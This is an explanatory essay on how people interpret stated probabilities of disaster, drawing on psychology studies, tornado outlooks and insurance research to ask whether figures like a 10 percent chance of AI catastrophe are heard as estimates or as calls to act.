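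Calman's cutoff is explicit, but most people don't use the words as he does. The psychologist Dianne Berry and her colleagues found in 2004 that students, and even doctors, took "high risk" to mean a probability of around 40 to 50 percent and "low risk" to mean 5 to 10 percent, which Calman would also have called high. If a doctor following his scale calls a 2 percent chance of a complication a high risk, a patient might reasonably think the complication is more than 20 times as likely as it is.

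Calman's scale causes part of the confusion because it labels a risk by its probability, with no guidance on what to do about it. A 2 percent chance of a mild rash and a 2 percent chance of death are both "high" on the scale, but they require very different precautions. The doctor could avoid most of the confusion by giving the percentage as well as the word, and saying whether the risk is a reason to change the treatment.

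### Tornado forecasts

The Storm Prediction Center, the part of the American National Weather Service that forecasts severe storms, publishes both a percentage and a category from 1 (marginal) to 5 (high). Its tornado percentages are the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a point. Its *SPC Convective Outlooks* warns that 15 percent is serious even though it sounds low. In the most tornado-prone parts of the country, the normal daily chance peaks at slightly above 2 percent, so 15 percent is about seven times as high.

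From late 2014 to 2025, the risk category depended mostly on the percentage. A 2 percent chance of a tornado was marginal, 5 percent was slight, and 10 percent was enhanced. Forecasters could add a label for significant tornadoes only where the chance of those was at least 10 percent. Bentley explains in *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks* that this threshold prevented forecasters from showing that a day with few tornadoes might have very violent ones. The label also didn't distinguish strong tornadoes from the most destructive ones.

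Since 3 March 2026, forecasters have stated the expected intensity separately. Level 1 means that the strongest tornado they would reasonably expect is an EF2, on a scale of damage from EF0 to EF5. Level 2 means an EF3 and level 3 an EF4. These levels are conditional, so they describe how bad a tornado could be if there is one. Forecasters then look up the category in a table:

| Chance of a tornado | No intensity level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
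|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Marginal | Marginal | Slight | Not used |
| 5% | Slight | Slight | Enhanced | Not used |
| 10% | Slight | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| 15% | Enhanced | Enhanced | Moderate | Moderate |
| 30% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 45% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 60% | Enhanced | High | High | High |

A 5 percent chance of a tornado at level 2 now gets the same category, "enhanced," as a 60 percent chance of mostly weak tornadoes. Under the old system, a 45 percent chance was always a high risk, and Bentley asks whether that many weak tornadoes deserved the name. The change fits the idea that the threshold for concern should fall as the harm rises. But people can no longer work out the percentage from the category, since "enhanced" covers everything from 5 to 60 percent.

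That isn't a problem as long as the forecasters also publish the percentage. They can check their percentages against what happens, since if they give many places a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of those places should have a tornado nearby. The categories don't oblige anyone outside the forecasting office to act, but a hospital that needs hours to move its patients can decide in advance to start at 5 percent, and a football club can wait for 15 percent.

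### Stating the estimate and the threshold separately

The asteroid rules have a published threshold, a separate estimate and an agreed response. The other cases are less complete, but each number can be identified as an estimate or a cutoff. Figures for AI catastrophe usually lack a threshold, a clear response or both. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent, for example, doesn't include the level he would accept. Yoshua Bengio has given both an estimate and a level he considers unacceptable, but "unacceptable" could mean that companies should do more testing or that they should stop. By contrast, even Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million came with a definite response, which was to abandon the bomb.

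Suppose a government asks three advisers whether it should require a licence for training the most powerful AI systems. Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and Carla puts it at 3 percent. Ana and Carla think a 2 percent chance would be enough to justify the licence. Ben, who thinks licensing would be expensive and not very effective, says the chance would have to be 20 percent. Ana and Carla therefore support the licence and Ben opposes it, even though his estimate is the same as Ana's and higher than Carla's.

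We can also use the two numbers to predict what could change each adviser's mind, which we couldn't do from the estimates of 10 percent and 3 percent alone. If new safety research halves all three estimates, Ana's falls to 5 percent and she still supports the licence, but Carla's falls to 1.5 percent and she no longer does. Ben was already against it, and a cheaper or better licensing scheme would do more to persuade him than another frightening experiment.

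Copying the asteroid rules would still be difficult. The three teams that tracked 2024 YR4 had the same observations and well-tested laws of motion, so they could agree on when the chance had passed 1 percent. But the two groups of experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had medians on either side of 1 percent, so they would disagree about whether a treaty with that threshold already required countries to act.

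Asylum law offers a less exact alternative. Immigration judges routinely apply a low threshold without calculating a probability, because the law defines what they must decide and what follows if the answer is yes. A regulator could likewise decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that a particular AI system would cause a catastrophe, and have a duty to require more testing if there is. Its decisions would still rest on judgment, and developers would no doubt challenge many of them, but the disputes would at least be about whether the evidence justified more testing rather than about what someone meant by 10 percent.

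## Do listeners hear a low number as "it could happen"?

A 10 percent chance of disaster is also a 90 percent chance of no disaster. Listeners who think mainly about the disaster may take the speaker to mean that it could happen, while those who think mainly about the 90 percent may find the same statement reassuring.

Psychologists call this feature of a probability expression its directionality. "A chance" has positive directionality because it turns attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" turns attention to its not happening. Directionality doesn't depend only on how high the probability is. Karl Halvor Teigen, the Norwegian psychologist who introduced the term, showed this with an example he retells in the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025). One imaginary forecaster says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and another says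 it is not quite certain. Two thirds of the people Teigen asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when he asked another group to suppose the price did reach $20, two thirds thought the first forecaster was more right. They gave more credit for drawing attention to the right outcome than for thinking it more likely.

### Finishing the sentence

In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun devised a simple test of directionality in which people finish a sentence with a reason. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...", people give reasons why prices would rise, such as growing demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ...", they give reasons why prices might not rise, such as new oil fields opening. People disagree widely about what percentage a word like "possible" stands for, but nearly everyone agrees on its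 direction.

Percentages give less consistent results. In *Ambiguous Probabilities* (2000), Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because ..." When the percentage was high, people mostly gave reasons for success. At 30 percent, they gave reasons for success about half the time, so they didn't agree on whether the speaker was hopeful or doubtful. But when the event was undesirable, most people gave reasons why it would happen even at percentages below 30.

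Since a catastrophe is extremely undesirable, people would probably finish "there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, because ..." by describing how the disaster could happen. If the chance were one in a billion, though, most people would presumably explain why the disaster is so unlikely.

Listeners' expectations also affect how they read a low number. Bilgin and Brenner (2013), in *Context affects the interpretation of low but not high numerical probabilities*, argue that people usually read high numbers as suggesting that the event will happen, but can read low numbers either way. In five experiments, they found that people's idea of how common an event is affected their reading of a low number more than a high one. They suggest that people start from what usually happens and then look for ways in which the number confirms it. For example, someone in a rainy city might take a 10 percent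 chance of rain to mean that it could rain, while someone in a desert would take it to mean that it probably won't. Context can affect how people read high numbers too. Windschitl and Weber gave people the same precise forecast, such as 70 percent, in different contexts, and found that they reported different degrees of certainty when they could answer without using numbers.

Nobody knows how common AI catastrophes are, so listeners have only their own expectations to go on. If they interpret a figure of 10 percent through those expectations, people who already fear a catastrophe may take it as confirmation that one could happen, and those who have never taken the danger seriously as confirmation that one probably won't.

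### Does a number sound like advice?

A listener can accept that a disaster could happen without concluding that the speaker wants anyone to act. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) tested how wording affects advice by asking people whether they would recommend a new and controversial migraine treatment to a patient. Nearly everyone in the group told that there was "some possibility" it would help her would have recommended it. Only a third of a second group, told that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, would have done so, although both phrases stand for a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. A third group got only a number, and 58 percent of them recommended the treatment.

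The people in the third group may all have taken the number as an estimate but disagreed about whether a one-in-three chance of relief was worth the trouble, which is a disagreement about the action threshold. Their split therefore doesn't mean that they misunderstood the number. Within each group that got words, most people agreed, probably because they took the wording as a hint about what the speaker would do.

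Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, similarly found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. If that is right, a bare "10 percent" is a poor way to tell people that a danger is likely enough to require action. Speakers who mean that need to say so, or add a phrase such as "even a 10 percent chance" that makes their attitude clear.

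Marianne's case differs from a warning because the uncertain event is a benefit and she bears most of the consequences herself. People may be quicker to interpret a number as a recommendation when the event is a disaster.

### Experiments with climate forecasts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tells its writers to call an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33 percent. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in all to test whether a positive phrase such as "a small probability" would work better.

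The first experiment confirmed that phrases that mean nearly the same probability can have opposite directions. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19 percent and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 15 percent. The experimenters then asked people to complete a sentence about whether an area would flood with either "it is close to the river" or "it is far from the river." When the sentence used "unlikely," 91 percent chose the reason against a flood. Only 21 percent chose it with "a small possibility." "A small probability" was more ambiguous, with 43 percent choosing it.

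In the fifth experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC forecast about whether global warming would reach 3°C. One version gave a numerical range. The experimenters asked readers whether the forecast drew their attention to the possibility that warming would reach 3°C or that it would not. They also asked how concerned readers were about the consequences of climate change, and how many climate scientists out of 100 they thought would agree with the forecast.

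| Wording of the forecast | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern, from 1 to 4 | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 34% | 2.64 | 42 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 75% | 2.66 | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 79% | 2.80 | 62 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 39% | 2.70 | 40 |

This is the most direct evidence that people hear a low number as "it could happen." Of those who saw the number, 79 percent thought it drew attention to the event, about as many as for "a small probability" and more than twice as many as for "unlikely." This doesn't show that they expected 3°C of warming or that they ignored the size of the number. In the first experiment, people could focus on a flood and still put its probability at about 15 percent, so a listener can take a low number both as a sign that something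 could happen and as an estimate of how likely it is.

The results for concern give no such support to the threshold reading. If people had taken "a 10–33% probability" to mean that the danger was high enough to require action, they should have been more concerned than people who read "unlikely." Juanchich and her colleagues had expected the wording to affect concern. People who read the number were slightly more concerned, but the differences between the four groups were small enough to be due to chance.

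This null result is weaker than it looks, because the question was about climate change in general. Most adults have a settled opinion on that, and one sentence about 3°C probably won't change it. One participant also commented that the negative wording could cause alarm, because it seemed to deny how serious the problem was. If several participants felt that way, "unlikely" and "a small probability" could have worried people equally for different reasons.

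In their sixth experiment, the researchers therefore asked 873 people how much concern and action a forecast was meant to trigger, rather than how concerned they felt. This time the wording made a clear difference. For both temperature and winter rain, people thought a forecast with "a small probability" was meant to cause more concern than one with "unlikely."

That is closer to the threshold reading, since people took the positive wording as a sign that the speaker wanted a response. But they may not have felt more concerned themselves, and this experiment compared only words. Juanchich and colleagues write in their discussion that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern, which is hard to reconcile with their fifth experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that wording affects what listeners think a speaker is trying to do more than it affects how worried the listeners are.

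### Sounding like a disagreement

The wording of a forecast also affects how much people think experts agree. In the fifth experiment, people thought that 62 out of 100 climate scientists would agree with the numerical forecast, but only 42 would agree that 3°C was "unlikely." This is probably because people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In an earlier study, Juanchich, Teigen and Gaëlle Villejoubert found that people more often called a 30 percent probability "unlikely" when somebody had just estimated 50 percent, and "a chance" when somebody had just estimated 10 percent. Someone who reads that a disaster is unlikely may therefore imagine that a more worried expert disagrees.

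If two financial analysts each say that a stock is "rather likely" to rise, people tend to conclude that a rise is "quite likely." *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), by Teigen and colleagues, shows that two positive phrases raise people's estimate even if each stands for a low probability, whereas two negative phrases lower it. The effect of positive phrasing is weaker with numbers.

A listener who hears five experts each say that there is "a chance" of disaster may end up thinking it more likely than any of the experts does. That could be reasonable if each expert had separate evidence, but not if all five had read the same paper. This mistake is a little harder to make with percentages, since five estimates of 10 percent still look like 10 percent.

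### From attention to evacuation

In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) tested whether directionality changes what people do. They had 55 people play a game in which they read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate an area. When players evacuated, they won 20 points if a landslide came and lost 5 if it didn't. When they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points if a landslide came and got nothing if it didn't.

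If p is the probability of a landslide, evacuating is worth 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average and staying is worth −50p, so players should evacuate when p is above an action threshold of 5/75, or about 6.7 percent. The real chance of a landslide was 1, 10, 33 or 66 percent, depending on the forecast, so evacuating was the better choice at every level except 1 percent. But the players saw these chances only in words. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's terms, such as "very unlikely," and half used positive equivalents, such as "a very small probability."

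At every level of risk, people evacuated more often after the positive wording than after the IPCC's wording. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6 percent of decisions, compared with 11 percent after the IPCC's wording, but they ordered unnecessary evacuations in 31 percent, compared with 17 percent. They made more mistakes overall but still scored more points, because an unnecessary evacuation lost them so few points.

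So a positive phrase can change behaviour as well as attention, at least in a game. It made players more cautious at every probability, including 1 percent, where evacuating wasn't worth it. If an unnecessary evacuation had lost players 50 points instead of 5, that extra caution would probably have lowered their scores. A player who knew the chance was 10 percent could have worked out the right choice with either penalty.

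The same paper has evidence that positive phrases don't always sound like "it could happen." In two other experiments, with 100 people each, Juanchich and colleagues asked how well each phrase went with reasons for and against an event. People thought that "there is a small likelihood that there will be a landslide" went better with vegetation holding the ground than with a steep slope. For all the low probabilities, the positive phrases leaned towards the event not happening, though less strongly than the IPCC's terms did.

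This partly conflicts with the 2025 experiments, in which people gave mostly reasons for a flood after "a small possibility." But people rated each combination in 2020 and chose a single reason in 2025. "Possibility" also directs attention to reasons the flood might happen, while "small" directs it to reasons it might not, so a modest change in the task could change which reasons people favor. A stated percentage has no word like "small," but listeners can still see that 10 is a low number.

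Verbal phrases, whether positive or negative, also convey very small risks poorly. Juanchich and her colleagues asked British students what probability the IPCC meant by "exceptionally unlikely," which the IPCC defines as at most 1 percent. Only 31 percent of their estimates were that low, even though the students could click a button to see the definition. For "an exceptionally small probability," the figure was 35 percent. American participants did better with both phrases, but a writer who needs readers to understand that a risk is below 1 percent should give the number.

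### What "can" happen

People talking about danger in ordinary conversation don't usually give a probability. In 1999 Teigen, Brun and Frydenlund studied how people explain why activities such as mountain climbing and drinking alcohol are risky. Experts often define risk as probability multiplied by severity. The people in the study always mentioned severity, but fewer than about 15 percent mentioned how probable or frequent the harm was. Teigen reports that they favoured the word "can," as in "you can fall and be killed."

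That explanation fits almost any level of risk, because a climber can fall and be killed on an easy path or a sheer cliff. Many people seem to find the possibility of a terrible outcome enough to explain why something is risky, so they may hear "10 percent" as a more formal way of saying "can." The study didn't test that, and people who leave probability out of their own explanations may still pay attention to it when someone else provides it.

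"Can" and "possible" also tend to refer to the most extreme outcomes. Teigen told his students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one prize of $1,000, then asked them to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win ..." Most of them wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again when asked to complete "it is almost impossible to win ..." Both answers make sense, since the prize exists and a ticket has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning it.

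People tend to use words such as "possible" and "unlikely" for outcomes at or beyond the end of the observed range, which psychologists call the extremity effect. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed people a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most near the middle. Roughly three quarters of the people completed "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the top value, though few of the batteries had lasted that long. People had used "can" in the same way in earlier battery studies.

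But when the researchers asked students what probability "possible" stood for in a sentence about a battery lasting three hours, the average answer was about 53 percent. So a speaker could use "possible" for something that happens 5 percent of the time, and a listener could take it to mean about an even chance.

*Improbable outcomes* (Teigen, Juanchich and Riege, 2013) reports five studies in which people mostly used "improbable" for things that had never happened in the data they saw. If a sample of batteries had lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 hours, people thought 5 or 6 hours was a better example of an improbable time than one that 10 percent of the batteries had reached. They also thought an improbable exam grade was one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. But when people translate "improbable" into a number, they usually say between 10 and 30 percent.

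The 2025 climate experiments found the same effect. In one, people saw a chart of 200 model projections of sea-level rise, all between 50 and 90 centimetres. When asked what rise was "unlikely," 60 percent chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with only 11 percent when the phrase was "a small possibility." People who answered every question about the chart correctly chose amounts outside the range as often as people who made mistakes, so misreading the chart doesn't explain these choices.

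This makes "unlikely" a risky word for a danger that experts take seriously. If an expert means a 20 percent chance but listeners picture something that no model predicts, they will see little reason to prepare for it. People use "possible" for outcomes within the predicted range but at the top of it, so listeners learn little from the word about how often the outcome happens.

Even "likely" depends on more than probability. Teigen describes a study of highway costs in which 79 percent of people said that a cost between $100 million and $110 million, in the middle of the range, was likely, though the chart gave it only a 16 percent chance. Few people called the highest or lowest costs likely, although each also had a 16 percent chance.

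### Does the extremity effect apply to percentages?

These studies apply only indirectly to a statement such as "there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction," because they are mostly about words, and about quantities that vary in size, such as hours or centimetres. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so a listener has no range of values from which to pick the highest.

Juanchich and colleagues tested both limits in the same 2013 paper. In one experiment, a man had won a car from a collection that was 65 percent black, 20 percent grey, 10 percent red and 5 percent white. When people had to name a "possible" colour, 84 percent chose black, the most common one. Colours have no natural order, so a colour could be extreme only by being rare, and most people didn't choose a colour for its rarity.

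In the other experiment, people completed sentences such as "There is around a 10% chance that a battery ... will last ... hours." Sixty-seven percent chose the shortest time, which exactly 10 percent of the batteries had lasted. Only 13 percent chose the longest, which 5 percent had reached, though most people should have chosen it if the extremity effect applied to numbers. Only 30 people saw the 10 percent version, and the results varied for other products, but on the whole people matched the number to the frequencies they were shown.

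This is good evidence that people can take a low number as an estimate and don't always hear it as "it could happen." But these people had a chart to check the number against. Without one, listeners who hear a figure for AI catastrophe may rely more on directionality and on what they already believe.

### "More than 10 percent"

Speakers often give a limit instead of a single figure. Sigrid Hohle and Teigen found in 2018 that the choice between a lower and an upper limit also affects whether people think of reasons for or against the outcome. When asked to explain why a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, most people gave reasons for the ice to melt. When the chance was "under 50%," they mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down, though the "under 50%" chance could well be the higher one, such as 45 percent compared with 31 percent. People also thought "possible"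 suited "more than" forecasts and "uncertain" suited "less than" ones.

These forecasts can also suggest a trend. A listener who hears "over 30 percent" may suppose that the chance has been rising and has just crossed a threshold, even if the speaker chose 30 only because it was a round number. But "more than" is so common in ordinary speech that it often carries no special emphasis. People use "more than X percent chance" for both likely and unlikely events, though they mostly use "less than" for chances of 50 percent or lower.

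Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent for human extinction within a decade gives only a lower bound. Most listeners would assume he meant something fairly close to 10 percent, because a speaker who thought the chance was 60 percent would normally say "over half." If his exact estimate were 15 percent, "under 20 percent" would be just as accurate, but listeners would probably think more about how people might survive.

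## Do people respond to the size of a small probability?

If people hear "a 10 percent chance of disaster" as a claim that the danger is high enough to act on, their reactions should jump somewhere between zero and a small chance and then stay roughly level, so they should react in much the same way to 5 or 20 percent. If they hear it as an estimate, their reactions should keep growing with the number.

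Asking people whether they would act can't settle this, because someone who takes the number as an estimate but has a low threshold for acting would also act at all three numbers. Asking how much they would pay is more informative. Escaping a 10 percent chance of losing a given sum is worth about ten times as much as escaping a 1 percent chance, so anyone who takes the number as an estimate has reason to pay much more to escape the larger chance.

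### Electric shocks and lost money

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked some people to imagine an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. They told some people that the chance of the bad outcome was 1 percent, and others that it was 99 or 100 percent. They then asked everyone how much they would pay to avoid it.

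*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the median payments. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid the shock, they would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. Making the shock 99 times as likely therefore raised the payment by less than half.

Presumably nobody would pay to avoid a shock that couldn't happen. If so, the payment rose by $7 over the first percentage point and by only $3 over the next 98. This pattern fits a threshold just as well as it fits the possibility reading, on which any chance at all is enough. Nobody tested a chance between zero and 1 percent, so we can't tell where the jump comes. Each person also saw only one probability, and someone asked how much they would pay at both 1 and 99 percent would probably have put the two amounts further apart.

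Sunstein considers what people would pay to avoid losing money consistent with the standard theory of rational choice. That is a bit generous, since people would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, which is an expected loss of 20 cents.

Rottenstreich and Hsee think that people respond to how an outcome makes them feel, and that probability matters less when the feeling is strong. They also tested this with something pleasant, asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When people were certain to get whichever prize they chose, 35 percent chose the kiss. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did.

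FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this result, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and records it as a failure. Among 7,218 people, 47 percent chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51 percent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original result.

Many Labs 2 did not repeat the experiment with shocks, but other research gives that experiment some support. In a later experiment, people asked for about as much money to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful shock as a certain one. Several researchers have also found that people choose differently between medical treatments than between sums of money. So people are probably less sensitive to probability when an outcome frightens them, but the exact figures of $7 and $10 deserve little weight.

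### Probability neglect

Sunstein calls it probability neglect when people react to how bad an outcome is but give little weight to how likely it is. He thinks large differences in probability usually affect people, but much less than they should, especially when they are frightened.

He tested this by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that it was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease eating away at the internal organs.

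| Risk of cancer | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 (median $25) | $133 (median $100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 (median $100) | $241 (median $100) |

With the gruesome description, the median student would pay $100 for either risk, as Sunstein expected. A tenfold increase in risk multiplied the average payment by 2.7 with the plain description and by 1.8 with the gruesome one. But each group had only about 20 students, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Sunstein acknowledges this and calls the result suggestive.

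The study gives better evidence that students responded to the size of the risk, though weakly. Across both descriptions, a tenfold increase in the risk only about doubled the average payment, from $104 to $221. The difference in payments is too large to attribute to chance, so the students did distinguish between the two very small probabilities.

The questionnaire may have hidden some of the students' sensitivity to the size of the risk. They had to tick $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 or "$800 or more." Anyone willing to pay $100 to remove the smaller risk would have needed to pay $1,000 to remove the larger one to keep the payments in proportion, but there was no $1,000 option.

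Other researchers have found even less response to differences between very small risks. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Each person in that study saw only one risk, and most of us don't know whether 1 in 100,000 is a large risk. But people may not respond in proportion even when they can compare two risks. In a study of road injuries, people would pay only 20 percent more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

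The size of a probability may affect people's feelings less than their decisions. In one experiment that Sunstein cites, people named the highest price they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices depended on the probability of a loss, but their reported worry hardly did. So a listener who is equally alarmed by a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe might still make different decisions about them.

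### Risks that people treat as zero

Research on insurance provides the strongest support for a threshold. People often treat a risk below a certain probability as if it were zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it. Above that probability, they will pay much more than the expected loss. Sunstein calls these small risks "off-screen" and says that slightly larger ones can come "on-screen" and change what people do.

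This threshold is closer to the lowest probability that people bother to think about than to an action threshold. Ignoring very small risks can be sensible for one person, who has limited time to worry. Sunstein points out that a government is in a different position, because a 1 in 500,000 risk of death would kill about 400 people if 200 million faced it.

The threshold also depends on how someone describes the risk. When researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips and has about a 1 percent chance of dying on one of them. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year if spread evenly, which sounds much easier to ignore.

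### The probability-weighting function

In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a formula for how people treat probabilities when they choose between gambles. In their theory, people multiply each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a gamble with one possible loss, which has probability p, the weight is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses implies that people give a 1 percent chance a weight of about 4 percent. In their formula, a probability p gets the weight p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), which equals p when δ is 1. They estimated δ at 0.69 for losses, so the weight for a 1 percent chance is 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^(1/0.69), or about 0.04.

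| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

People give small probabilities more weight than they should, and among these the first percentage point matters most. Going from zero to 1 percent adds 4 points of weight, from 1 to 2 percent a little over 2, and from 9 to 10 percent about 1. The last percentage point, from 99 percent to certainty, adds about 5.5. The unusually large effect of going from no chance to a small chance partly fits the threshold reading.

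But the weight keeps rising as the probability increases. People give a 10 percent chance more than four times the weight of a 1 percent chance. They would give the two the same weight if they heard both only as "likely enough to act on." The curve describes people who are less sensitive to probability than they should be, with no sudden jump at a threshold.

The curve also describes Rottenstreich and Hsee's results for money quite well. Without the theory's other adjustments, it predicts that people will pay about 80 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and about $19 to avoid a 99 percent chance, close to the actual $1 and $18. It fails badly for the shock, where payments differed by a factor of only 1.4, although the curve gives a 99 percent chance 24 times the weight of a 1 percent chance. Human extinction is surely more like the shock than like losing $20, so reactions to it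 may vary less with probability than the curve suggests.

The original experiments on which Kahneman and Tversky based the theory have replicated well. Inter Press Service's *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020) reports that a team put 17 of their questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16. The figure of 0.69 is less certain, because the shape of the curve can change with the probabilities and amounts that experimenters offer.

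Overweighting a small probability in a decision is also different from overestimating it. The economist Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, notes that people in these experiments know the exact probabilities. Many would rather pay $5 than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000, although they know the expected loss is also $5. He adds that overestimating a probability is a mistake, but that overweighting one is less clearly a mistake. A listener who reacts strongly to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe may therefore have understood the estimate and care a great deal about avoiding the outcome.

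People can also underweight rare events. Barberis describes experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in which people learned the odds by sampling from a gamble instead of reading them. They gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because some stopped sampling before one had come up. This may help explain why someone who has driven safely for decades can dismiss the risk of a crash but worry about a disaster they have only read about.

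### Does a worse outcome sound more likely?

The severity of an outcome can also change what probability people think a speaker has in mind. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that how people interpreted probability words depended on both how serious the event was and how common they thought it was. In one of the experiments, described by Patt and Schrag (2003) in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people imagined a doctor using the same phrase, such as "slight chance," about warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor meant.

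People generally take a phrase such as "possibly" to stand for a higher probability when the medical condition it describes is more severe. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found a similar effect for environmental risks in 2011. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suggest in *Tactful, or doubtful?* (2006) that listeners hear some of these phrases as politeness. If a doctor says that you will "possibly" become deaf, you may suspect that the doctor is fairly sure and is trying to break the news gently. In their experiment, the effect of severity depended on whether people interpreted the word this way.

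Listeners tend to assume that "a slight chance" means a higher probability when the illness is more serious. If the phrase meant "enough of a chance to do something about," we'd expect the opposite, because a worse outcome justifies a precaution at a lower probability.

A percentage leaves less room for this kind of guessing, though context still has some influence. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment on the chance of catching malaria during a trip. People who thought the trip was to Honolulu tended to describe the probability they had read with phrases such as "quite unlikely". When later asked to recall the number, people who thought the trip was to Calcutta remembered a higher one.

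Bilgin and Brenner found that context affects people's interpretation of low percentages more than high ones. Two listeners could therefore react differently to "10 percent" even if both take it as an estimate.

### How likely is this patient to hurt someone?

People who have to give a probability may also use it to express something other than an estimate. Slovic and Monahan (1994) tested this in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* with judgments about mental patients. At the time, most American states allowed hospitals to hold people against their will if they were mentally ill and dangerous, so "dangerous" was a threshold for action.

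In one study, 191 people, most of them students, read 32 short descriptions of imaginary patients. The descriptions included things like whether the patient had ever assaulted anyone and how often the patient got angry. For each patient, participants estimated the probability that the patient would harm someone in the next three years. They then said whether the patient was dangerous, and whether they would use coercion if the patient refused to go to hospital.

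About half the students gave the probability on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The others used a scale with many more small numbers, running from less than 1 in 1,000 to "greater than 40%" and including 1, 2 and 5 percent. Slovic and Monahan then gave eight of the descriptions to 137 forensic mental health clinicians, who had been in practice for 12 years on average.

| | Students, 0–100% scale | Students, small-number scale | Clinicians, 0–100% scale | Clinicians, small-number scale |
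|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Patients they would coerce | 49% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

The choice of scale strongly affected the probabilities students gave for the same patients. On the 0–100 scale, nearly half their answers were 50 percent or higher. On the small-number scale, fewer than 3 percent were above 40 percent. The small-number averages are slightly rough because the researchers had to count every answer of "greater than 40%" as 70 percent, but this can't account for such a large difference.

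Judgments about danger and coercion changed much less. The students were somewhat less likely to call a patient dangerous after using the small-number scale. The clinicians made both judgments about as often with either scale, even though the average probability they gave was less than half as high on the small-number scale.

A 20 percent estimate alone didn't show whether the clinicians considered a patient dangerous. When they gave a patient a 20 percent chance of harming someone on the 0–100 scale, they called that patient dangerous 2 percent of the time. When they gave the same estimate on the small-number scale, they did so 53 percent of the time.

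If the clinicians had started with a firm estimate and compared it with a fixed threshold, the scale shouldn't have changed their probabilities so much. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which patients were worrying enough to need action, and to have picked a high or low number to match on the scale they were given, so in that respect their numbers behaved like threshold claims.

Most of the students also had something like a threshold. Slovic and Monahan put each student's probabilities in order and looked for the point where "not dangerous" changed to "dangerous." Among students who used the 0–100 scale and didn't give every patient the same label, about three quarters came within three answers of a clean switch. The median switching point was 60 percent on that scale but 20 percent on the small-number scale. On both scales, this was about 60 percent of the way up the list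 of options.

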